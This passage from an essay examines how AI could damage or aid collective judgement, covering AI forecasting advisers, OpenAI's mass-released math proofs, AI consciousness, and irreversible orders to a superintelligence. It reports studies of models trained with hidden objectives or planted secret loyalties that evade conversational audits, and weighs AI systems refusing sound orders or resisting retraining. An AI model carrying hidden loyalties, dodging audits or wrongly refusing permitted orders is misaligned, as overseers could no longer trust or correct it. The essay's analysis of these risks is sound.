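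Leaders also need conditional forecasts, which compare what will happen if they demolish the stations with what will happen if they don't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the rejected option.

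AI may stop improving near the level of the best people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of what happens is random. Even at today's level, AI makes good forecasts far cheaper. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports paying $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and would have taken a human team weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

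### Would leaders listen?

A leader who is attached to a plan may never ask a private adviser the question whose answer would rule it out. A published forecast is harder to avoid, because journalists can quote it, opponents can ask why the leader disagrees with it, and the leader's own chatbot may find it. In the electricity story, a public estimate that a windless freeze comes once in twenty years would have given Ingrid something to cite.

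Alexander is pessimistic about the short term, because governments already adopt policies that no expert supports, and AI advice may not stop them. He also describes resisting AI forecasts himself. He asked two AI forecasters how likely a US–China treaty to slow AI development was, a cause his movement has backed heavily, and they answered 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He decided that they were probably unreliable on this kind of question. He may well be right, but a minister could say the same about any forecast she disliked. In the longer term, he thinks a run of accurate forecasts might gradually rebuild respect for expertise.

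Accurate forecasts could also widen the gap between leaders and everyone else. Forethought describes a future in which companies and governments with a lot of computing power easily distract the public, but lose track of what is true themselves because their AI systems learn from the same polluted information. A footnote describes the opposite case, in which elites still understand what is happening and choose to leave everyone else confused indefinitely. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely or more worrying.

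One AI forecasting company told Hürriyet Daily News that its quickest buyers are hedge funds, which gives some support to the second version. A fund with a profitable forecast has good reason to keep it secret. Yet at $8 a question, newspapers and opposition parties can afford forecasts too. Elites can also be well informed about some things and deluded about others. A fund's AI may be excellent at predicting oil prices, where its forecasts are corrected against the market every day, but poor at advising what a society should do over fifty years.

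The two versions call for different remedies. Better advisers would help confused leaders, but would give more power to leaders who wanted the public confused. Publishing the forecasts helps in both cases.

### Measures against each step

Governments could buy AI advisers from separate developers, but those advisers may still make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across companies. A buyer should therefore test candidates on the same questions and choose a pair that gets different ones wrong. Adding more advisers doesn't always help. In Metaculus' spring tournament, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse as weaker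 bots joined.

Leaders, like the pharmacists, could record their own answers before reading the adviser's. If their estimates of the risk ranged from 1 to 30 percent before they read the adviser's answer and were all 1 percent afterward, they would know their agreement came from the adviser. This would work best in a meeting, on paper, for the few decisions that would be hard to reverse.

Dissenters need protection and better tools. The US State Department has had a formal dissent channel since 1971, with rules that promise a reply and forbid reprisals. The reply process puts the objection in front of senior officials, though they don't have to change course. Ingrid also needed her own AI, which could have corrected her two small mistakes and found the studies that supported her. This would have cost almost nothing and removed much of the adviser's apparent advantage over her.

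Logs of leaders' conversations with an AI adviser would let outsiders see what the leaders asked and what the adviser left out. Tech.eu's account of ministers' chatbot use came from a freedom of information request, so outsiders can already get some of this information. But cabinet discussions need some secrecy, and leaders who expect publication may switch to their private phones. An audit office or parliamentary committee could instead read the logs in confidence and compare a sample of the adviser's summaries with the original reports.

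A planted bias is much harder to audit for. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that conversational tests usually missed a planted loyalty even when the auditor knew whom the model served, while checks of the training data worked better. A government should therefore insist on an independent inspection of the training data before it buys an AI adviser. Developers may resist because the data is valuable, and few governments could demand this from a foreign company, so smaller countries might have to make the demand jointly.

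Published accuracy records would expose many accidental biases and some flattery, but they are weakest on rare disasters. If a windless freeze has a 5 percent chance each winter, there is a 60 percent chance that ten winters will pass without one, and if they do, an adviser that puts the annual risk at 1 percent will look right. Scoring the adviser every month on smaller predictions, such as the number of windless days, would reveal the error much sooner. A flattering or planted bias might still appear only in the few decisions that matter to the person it serves, and a good record on everything else would make leaders trust the adviser more.

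## Discoveries and upheavals arrive faster than society can absorb them

The leaders who demolished the gas power stations had a biased adviser, but the sixth story, also invented, involves no bias, flattery or lies. A country's laboratories use AI that is very good at biology, while the health ministry is trying to wipe out a common childhood virus.

1. Discovery speeds up. In three years the laboratories announce as many findings as biologists made in the previous thirty.
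2. Claims outrun the people who can check them. Petra runs the national institute that repeats important experiments. About 3,300 claims reach her each year and her staff can check 300, so after three years 9,000 are waiting.
3. Some true findings overturn deep beliefs. One that she confirms is that catching the virus as a child makes people more likely to believe in God.
4. New movements offer certainty. One tells its members to take every treatment the AI suggests, and another tells them to refuse any medicine discovered since the AI arrived. Both grow quickly, because hardly anyone has time to read the reports.
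5. Institutions act on an outdated picture of the world. The ministry's handbook is four years old and lists the virus as the cause of a mild fever, so the vaccinations go ahead. Report 6,112 in Petra's queue shows that the virus also protects children against a deadly pneumonia. At 300 checks a year, she would reach it in about twenty years.

The warning was public, but it never reached the people who could act on it. If it had, many of them would have taken it as just another argument in the debate about God.

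### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They compare the growth of human research effort, which is less than 5 percent a year, with the growth of AI. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make the same computing power about three times as effective each year. When they include later refinements to the models, they estimate that AI has been improving as if computing power alone grew more than 30-fold a year.

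Growth this fast is easy to miss while AI does little of the work. Suppose people do 100 units of research and AI does 1, and that each year the human share of the work grows by 4 percent while AI's output grows tenfold. The total rises from 101 units to 114 after one year, 208 after two, and 1,112 after three. This invented example shows how a country could see almost no change for a while and then very rapid change.

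MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

If progress became ten times faster, people would struggle to keep up because they can't think, argue or learn ten times faster. Living through a century of progress in a decade would be like living through an ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have their own schedules. In 2020, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' notice. At ten times the speed, ten months'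 worth of events would happen in that month.

The argument is weaker for research that depends on slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development. The example of Petra's country may therefore be unrealistic, because however clever their AI was, biologists would have to wait decades to learn what a childhood infection does to adults.

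### Four dangers to judgement

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* names four developments that could damage a society's judgement in such a period:

- Super-persuasion: anyone can hire the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers and lobbyists to argue for a falsehood.
- Resistance to valid arguments: people who know that AI can argue for anything stop changing their minds even when an argument is good, as in the story of the sea barrier.
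- Viral ideologies: AI helps someone search for ideas that spread well, whether or not they are true. Medieval Christians believed for centuries that Jews murdered children for their blood. False beliefs often die out because they get their holders into trouble, but this check weakens if AI keeps people fed and safe whatever they believe.
- Neglected considerations: AI discovers something as important as evolution, and society fails to take it seriously because of inertia, vested interests or plain stubbornness.

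Petra's country suffers mainly from viral ideologies and neglected considerations, neither of which requires anyone to lie.

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think AI will probably improve reasoning overall, since it can also check facts, make forecasts and advise on policy. They assume competition will favour honest models because users will prefer them. The experiments on flattery are evidence against this assumption, because participants gave higher ratings to the assistant that told them they were right.

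### Would shared judgement collapse?

*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, an essay responding to MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates a 70 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, if one happens, would cause "epistemic collapse", a breakdown in how humanity decides what is true. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks an explosion is 50 percent likely would put the chance of both at 35 percent.

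The essay mainly argues that the proposed remedies need the stability they are supposed to provide. Community Notes works because its users mostly agree about what counts as evidence. AI forecasters can earn trust through a good record, but building one takes years. People whose beliefs are under attack may be unable to tell "augmented wisdom" from "augmented manipulation", so some will accept everything AI tells them and others will reject it all. The essay also describes a scenario in which people who refuse to enhance their brains become like children in a world run by adults they cannot understand.

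The writer later called much of this language "overly dramatic" and gave the specific claims only 30 percent confidence. In March 2026, the writer added that Forethought's proposed tools for collective reasoning would probably prevent collapse if society managed to adopt them. The 70 percent figure is one person's judgement of how likely a vaguely defined event is if another uncertain event happens, so it deserves little weight as a forecast.

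One reader gave good reasons to stay calm. People can hold wild beliefs about the age of the Earth because those beliefs hardly affect their lives, but nearly everyone is right about which side of the road to drive on. Most people also already defer to experts on questions they could never check themselves, and the reader saw no reason why they would ignore an AI with a perfect record of predictions. Many people still reject evolution more than 150 years after Darwin, yet their countries have working hospitals, which supports the reader's view.

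This defence fails when a mistaken belief causes harm late or harms someone other than the person who holds it. A driver on the wrong side of the road notices the mistake at once, but Petra's ministry would notice its mistake only after the vaccinations. A society choosing what to tell a superintelligence might notice its mistake too late to choose again.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

Mathematicians have already faced a version of Petra's queue. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 results from a newer model. About 42 percent of those results, or roughly 156, had Lean proofs, which left about 216 without one, compared with none in August.

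Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims full solutions for 63 percent of the 372. On average, each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If two specialists needed a month each to check one manuscript, checking only the 216 results without Lean proofs would take 36 person-years.

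OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Reports differ on who caught the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

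The second Infobae article, from late November, still gives the share with Lean proofs as 42 percent. In it, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one had a Lean proof.

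Only three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn and 14 revised so far, but these counts don't include errors in proofs that nobody has read. A mistake in one proof can also undermine others that rely on it. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page solution to a famous question about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three had a 90 percent chance of being right, the whole argument would have only a 73 percent chance.

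### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from accepted rules, but a person still has to confirm that it is the right conclusion. Having to check only the conclusion can save a lot of work. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement of that result is nine lines long, so a mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

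Skipping that last step causes confusion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the computer-checked proof, written in Lean, didn't match the argument in the paper. Mathematicians had by then spent several weeks studying the paper, partly because of a computer check that didn't cover its argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

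A computer can also confirm a result that nobody understands. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim, who did not know whether anyone understood an October proof that had made his own work easier. The same article says that in November a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and that researchers have since verified it. If that second-hand account is right, the new proof overtook October's zeta result in less than two months.

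Mathematicians have coped well with at least one threat to an old belief. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 assumption about how slow certain computations must be. Hundreds of papers rely on the hypothesis. According to Inc. Russia, citing The Verge, two of the three experts checking the claim helped to formulate the hypothesis. The experts asked OpenAI to publish the proof and its Lean version immediately, and it did.

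Most fields have nothing like Lean because their claims don't follow from agreed rules. No axiom implies that a virus protects against pneumonia. Somebody has to compare children who caught the virus with children who didn't, and a computer that reruns the calculations can't tell whether the nurses recorded the cases correctly. In medicine, at least, slow experiments limit how fast new claims appear as well as how fast they can be checked. Philosophy and political theory may have a worse problem because they don't need a laboratory. AI could produce arguments there as fast as it produces proofs, and people would still disagree about the premises.

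### Is the machine conscious?

Whether AI systems can have experiences is one such question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that scientists don't know the criteria for consciousness even in living things. Asking the AI doesn't help, because companies have reasons to train it to give either answer. People want companions that seem to have feelings, whereas a developer that sells AI labour prefers models that deny having any.

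In 2025, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults. The median researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30 percent. For 2100, the figures were 70 and 60 percent. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that such systems would never exist, and the median member of the public gave 25 percent. Both groups were divided on what rights or protections such systems should have.

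Being wrong about whether AI systems can suffer could be terrible either way. If they can, companies may create millions of suffering beings. If they can't, giving them rights would needlessly give them power, and a rule of one vote per AI would favour whichever system copied itself fastest. New evidence is unlikely to refute a movement that is certain of either answer, because there is no accepted test for whether an AI can suffer.

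Governments can still act sensibly under this kind of uncertainty. In 2022, Britain extended its animal sentience law to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of the evidence, without waiting for a theory of consciousness. AI may be a harder case, because AI systems could campaign for their own rights and be copied quickly and in huge numbers.

### Will institutions have time?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the main reasons to expect a slower transition. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change, and is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.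 Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, which would leave time for laws and habits to adjust.

This argument is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for beliefs. A finding about God and a virus can upset people on the day they hear it, without any company adopting anything. Similarly, 722 manuscripts reached mathematicians in one day without the mathematicians having to adopt anything. OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians.

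Slow adoption can also cause the problem. An agency that takes ten years to change its procedures avoids hasty mistakes with new tools, but it spends those years acting on old knowledge. The danger depends on how quickly the facts that matter to the agency change, and for most agencies they still change slowly. Mathematics is a poor guide to other fields because AI can do so much of it without work in the physical world. The sixth story depends on AI speeding up practical research too, which is still a forecast.

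### Shortening the queue

Weyl, Evans and White (2026) explain in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that once text and code cost almost nothing to produce, people's capacity to check them becomes the scarce resource. They say that AI-written research has made traditional peer review "functionally obsolete". That is an overstatement for most subjects, but AI-written research is weakening peer review.

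Changing the order in which her staff check claims would help Petra much more than hiring more checkers. Even if she doubled her staff, the queue would still grow by 2,700 claims a year. Suppose 100 of the waiting claims bear on something the government is about to do. If her staff checked those first, they would finish them in four months and find the pneumonia report in time. AI could do the sorting, and a mistake in sorting would be less harmful than a mistake in checking, as long as Petra also tested a random sample of the claims it ranked low.

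The organisations that produce the claims could do more of the checking. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. The company has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results but has given no dates. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI consulted about the October release, has urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind each result. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the October proofs. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge how far to trust the model on new problems.

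AI can help translate proofs into Lean, so a rule requiring a Lean version of every AI-generated proof would probably get easier to follow each year. In other sciences, laboratories could attach their raw data, their analysis code and a prediction that somebody else can test. A computer could then catch arithmetic mistakes, leaving Petra's staff to repeat the experiments. These measures would not help with questions about AI consciousness.

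### Citizens' assemblies and the Habermas Machine

When a finding overturns a deep belief, people have to confirm it and also decide what to do about it. One way to decide is through a citizens' assembly, in which a group chosen by lottery hears experts, argues and makes recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens began meeting in October 2016 and recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. In May 2018, 19 months after the first meeting, 66 percent of voters agreed. If a century of change were packed into a decade, almost 16 years' worth of events would have happened in those 19 months.

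AI might make deliberation faster. The best-known test is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It works in four stages:

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the statement that does best in a simulated election.
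3. The members read the leading drafts and write criticisms.
4. The system uses the criticisms to produce a revised statement.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Independent judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Group members' views moved closer together after the process, which didn't happen when people simply exchanged opinions. The successful statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms and didn't just repeat the majority view. A virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population produced similar results.

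The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than professionals, and 56 percent is a modest lead. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that believed the ministry's old handbook would have reached a clear, fair and popular agreement to vaccinate. It would therefore be most useful after Petra's staff had confirmed the report, when people with different religious beliefs still had to agree on what to do about pneumonia.

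Some politicians already use related tools. Weyl and colleagues describe Taiwan's vTaiwan process, which finds statements that opposing groups both support, and Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to turn citizens' comments into policy proposals. They give no trial results for either. Anyone who controls such a system could bias its summaries, so participants need to see the original comments and be able to reject the draft.

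### A slower pace

Several AI company leaders called in 2026 for the industry to pace its progress, but it is still unusual for outsiders to be allowed to discuss a company's speed. *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI's advisory group can comment publicly on the company's effect on mathematics, but will not advise it on how quickly to advance its mathematical research.

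Slowing discovery just to stop the queue growing, without hiring anyone, would mean that Petra's country gave up 3,000 claims a year, some of which would be cures. Delaying only the announcements would sacrifice less, but people in the laboratories would then know things that the public didn't. The better argument for a slower pace comes from the later steps of the story. More checkers and better software can confirm a discovery within days, but a believer who has just learned about the virus may need years to decide what it means for her faith.

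## How a confused society could give an irreversible command

The countries in the six stories could all recover, at least in part, from their mistakes. The builders could give up on the sea barrier, and Petra's ministry could stop vaccinating once somebody read the report. Suppose that one of these countries has a superintelligence that obeys orders. An order might become irreversible because it destroys something, such as a city, or because it gives power to people who won't return it. It might also include an instruction to defend the result. Rulers have often declared that a law would last forever, but later generations had to enforce it and lost interest, whereas a superintelligence might keep enforcing it.

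### Who could give the order

The head of an AI company would probably have the first chance to give an irreversible command, because the company's staff would use the system before anyone else and outsiders might not know it existed. A government could then take over the company or put pressure on it, as the US government pressured Anthropic in a smaller dispute. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Control could also belong to an alliance of governments, or to voters through a referendum.

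A company head can decide in an afternoon, but biased advisers could be enough to mislead that one person. A referendum is harder to mislead because millions of people would have to be wrong, though AI persuasion and fake evidence can reach that many people at once. Voters also depend on whoever writes the question, and a majority can vote away a minority's rights.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is one of the few people who might someday have this choice. He wrote in a January essay that it is "deeply unclear whether our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity" to use the power AI will bring (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

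### How rivals shorten deliberation

In this invented example, a government wants a year to examine an order. Giving the order today would carry a 40 percent chance of disaster, and a year's work would cut this to 10 percent. But a rival country is building its own superintelligence, and each month it has a 10 percent chance of finishing and giving its own order first. After twelve months, the government would have only a 28 percent chance of still being first.

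If the government thinks the rival's order would certainly be disastrous, waiting raises the total risk from 40 to 75 percent, so it should hurry. If it thinks the rival is only as likely to blunder as the government itself is today, waiting lowers the risk to 32 percent. The break-even point is a 52 percent chance that the rival's order would be disastrous. Two countries that no longer share evidence may both overestimate this chance and rush as a result.

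Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to two prisoners who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The two countries are in an easier position. If the government knew that its rival was waiting too, the risk would fall to 10 percent and it would gladly wait, so it needs a way to check. Companies that lose customers by waiting are closer to the prisoner's dilemma, because each would be tempted to hurry even if it knew the others were waiting.

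### Four bad orders

The builders' party, which won the vote on the sea barrier, gives the first of four invented orders: "Protect this coast, and never let a future government abandon it." Its members have heard for years that only dishonest software could turn anyone against the barrier, so they think they are protecting later voters from manipulation. The seabed keeps sinking, and holding back the sea costs more every decade. Error correction has failed here because the party can't imagine that it is wrong. Later generations could at least see the ground sinking. If the party had instead made a religious or moral doctrine permanent, they might never have physical evidence that it was wrong.

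In another country, ministers watch a fake video of a neighbour's soldiers loading missiles. The neighbour invites inspectors and releases genuine footage of its empty launch sites, but the ministers dismiss the footage as more AI video. They order their system to disable the neighbour's army and remove its government before the attack they expect. The two countries no longer have evidence they both trust, so the neighbour cannot prove that it is harmless.

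In the early 1980s, Moscow told its intelligence officers abroad to look for signs of a coming Western nuclear attack. The West planned no such attack, but some officers sent alarming reports they didn't believe, because Moscow kept asking for them. The scare passed without a war, and Soviet leaders had years to discover their mistake.

The third order comes from the wheat farmers. They have finally agreed that a fungus is killing their crops, and most of them want to burn the infected fields, but nobody will go first. Four votes lead to nothing. An AI system already runs the railways well, so in a fifth vote the farmers tell it to run the country and not to ask them again. They give this order because they know what to do but are tired of failing to do it together.

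Taking no part in politics for a year might do people little harm. Over a longer period, they would forget how to make political decisions, as the pharmacists forgot how to work out a dose. Forethought adds that people have so far needed fairly accurate beliefs to gain and keep influence. If AI makes all the decisions, people could hold much less accurate beliefs without losing anything, so they would have little reason to correct them.

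Petra's government gives the last order. It is short of money, so it sells its treaty right to a tenth of the asteroid belt for a year's tax revenue and tells its AI system to enforce the contract forever. A paper in Petra's queue describes how to turn those asteroids into more living space than there is on Earth, but the people who signed never saw it, so they didn't know what the country was losing. A thirty-year lease would also have raised money, and it would have left them time to read the paper. A government could make the same mistake with political rights, for example by giving every copy of an AI system a permanent vote before anyone knows whether such systems can suffer.

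### Asking the system to make things better

A hopeful reply is that nobody needs to give such specific orders. People could tell the system to make things better and leave the details to it, since language models can already work out fairly well what people mean by a vague request. Someone with an obedient superintelligence could also help everyone on Earth and give up almost nothing, whereas past rulers had to worry about losing their power or their lives. Even a leader who was only slightly more kind than cruel might produce a very good world.

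This helps more with selfish leaders than with confused ones. The frightened ministers would have said that removing their neighbour's government made things better, and the builders would have said the same about the barrier. If the system follows its owner's idea of "better", it will also act on the owner's mistakes. Defining "better" by a measure such as reported satisfaction would repeat the problem with thumbs-up ratings. If the system uses its own idea, people have already handed over the decision and have to hope that its training gave it good values.

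Another option is to tell the system to do what people would want if they understood more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed together for longer as a society, and it would act where those predicted wishes agreed. Marta, for example, wants a ban on the new seed because she wants to save her wheat. If she knew about the fungus, she would want to burn the field. A system that worked this out would help her more than one that banned the seed.

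This works well when the mistake is about a fact and the aim is clear, but it is harder to apply to values. Marta has never thought much about how far animals matter. She might reach one view if she read philosophy and then worked on a pig farm, and a different view if she did them in the opposite order. Either way, she would know more than she does now. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that there may be no fact about which idealised version of a person is the right one. If there is no such fact, a confused society would have to choose between the versions while it was still confused.

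The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have discussed leaving more of the thinking to people. In a "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what future to aim for. It would do nothing irreversible in the meantime. But somebody would have to prevent everyone else from doing anything irreversible, and giving anyone that much power is itself close to a decisive command.

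More time may not lead to better views either. Forethought warns that some people may ask their AI assistants to keep them from being persuaded of views that they find reprehensible but that may be correct. Communities could press their members to do the same. People who began a long reflection with these filters in place could spend a thousand years confirming what they already believed.

Both proposals can also fail once the system gives its answer. If it tells the builders that on reflection they would abandon the barrier, they may conclude that the movers have tampered with it. Forethought sees this as a particular danger in ethics, which has few objective standards. People who have deliberated badly may no longer agree with others about which ways of deliberating to trust. The builders will probably veto the answer if they can, but if they can't, any flaw in how the system predicted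 their wishes may become permanent.

Researchers could test a modest version of this now. They could ask a model to predict what people will think about a question after studying it for a month, then have those people study it and compare their views with the prediction. Accurate predictions would give rival groups some reason to trust the method before they saw its prediction about their own dispute, though the test would not show whether a month of study had made anyone wiser.

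### Should the system obey?

A system that obeys orders literally is fairly predictable but very easy to misuse. If it were ordered to ensure that no missile ever flies again, it might also stop the rockets that carry weather satellites. A system that follows the intention behind an order would avoid this, but it would still remove the harmless neighbour's government, because the ministers intended that.

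A second possibility is that the system explains its objections and then does what people decide. It could have told the ministers that the missile video was fake, though they might have ignored it. But AI has already out-persuaded champion debaters, and if a superintelligence were far more persuasive, people could never resist its advice, so their approval would no longer protect anyone from its mistakes. People could limit the system to one page of objections and give the same page to the leader's opponents, who would at least notice if it was misleading.

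Refusal has an important advantage over both. If the system wrongly refuses a good order, people can usually give it again next month, but they can't undo a bad order once the system has carried it out. The main exception is an emergency in which a month's delay would also be disastrous.

But most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 important orders would be disastrous, and that the system refuses 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. It would block 45 disastrous orders and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be wrong. Leaders who had seen so many wrong refusals would want a way to override the system, and they might use it to override a correct refusal when the stakes were highest.

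A system that refuses orders may also be harder to correct if its own values are wrong. One compromise is to let it decline to act but never resist people who want to stop or retrain it. Bad leaders could then retrain it until it agreed. They could also give the order to another system, so refusal protects people only if every system that could carry out the order would refuse it. According to TechRadar, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the same arrangement after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms.

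### Rules for giving an order

Since every kind of system can fail, people also need rules for giving orders. The first orders could expire after a year unless people renewed them, but that is not enough, because an order that disarmed all of a government's opponents for a year would probably become permanent. A better test is whether the people who lose from an order could still get it reversed.

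Waiting periods would help against sudden fear and one-off persuasion. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of one conversation faded within months, so a long enough wait might undo it. A wait would help less against the influence of an assistant that leaders consult every day. Rivals would also have to accept the same waiting period and check that the others kept to it.

Several people could each hold a key. In the United States, officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. This protects the country from a rogue officer, but not from a mistaken president. For an invented example with five keyholders, let each approve a bad order 30 percent of the time and a good one 90 percent of the time:

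| Approvals needed | Bad orders that pass | Good orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.2% | 59% |
| Four of five | 3% | 92% |

These results assume that the keyholders judge independently. If all five read the same AI summary, a bad order could pass almost 30 percent of the time under either rule. The keys should therefore go to people from opposing camps who use different sources.

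Requiring broad consent would extend the same idea to the public. In October 2025, a statement by scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Public support means less if one side has much better persuasion tools. A rule could require a majority in each opposing camp, much as Community Notes requires approval from raters who usually disagree. But any large camp could then block any decision, and the deadlock might exhaust people until they gave up on deciding, as the farmers did.

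The best first command may be for the AI to help people reason together again without doing anything they couldn't undo. A faction might count agreement with its own views as good reasoning, so the command should name results that the faction's opponents can check, such as how soon officials respond to the first evidence of a hazard. The AI could make these results look better than they are, for example by hiding early evidence of hazards, so people outside its control would have to check them.

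Developers can also write limits into a model's published principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude prohibits the model from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. This would cover a company head who tried to take over a country, but it may not cover the farmers' lawful vote or the sale of the asteroids, where nobody seizes anything. A broader rule could make the model decline any order that later majorities could not reverse, even a lawful one. But the developer can rewrite the principles, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

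### What the 2026 pacing proposals cover

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone (text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

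The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws soon made a stronger appeal, saying in a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to what employees have.
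2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with pacing and promised to bring in evaluators too, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though neither endorsed the whole plan.

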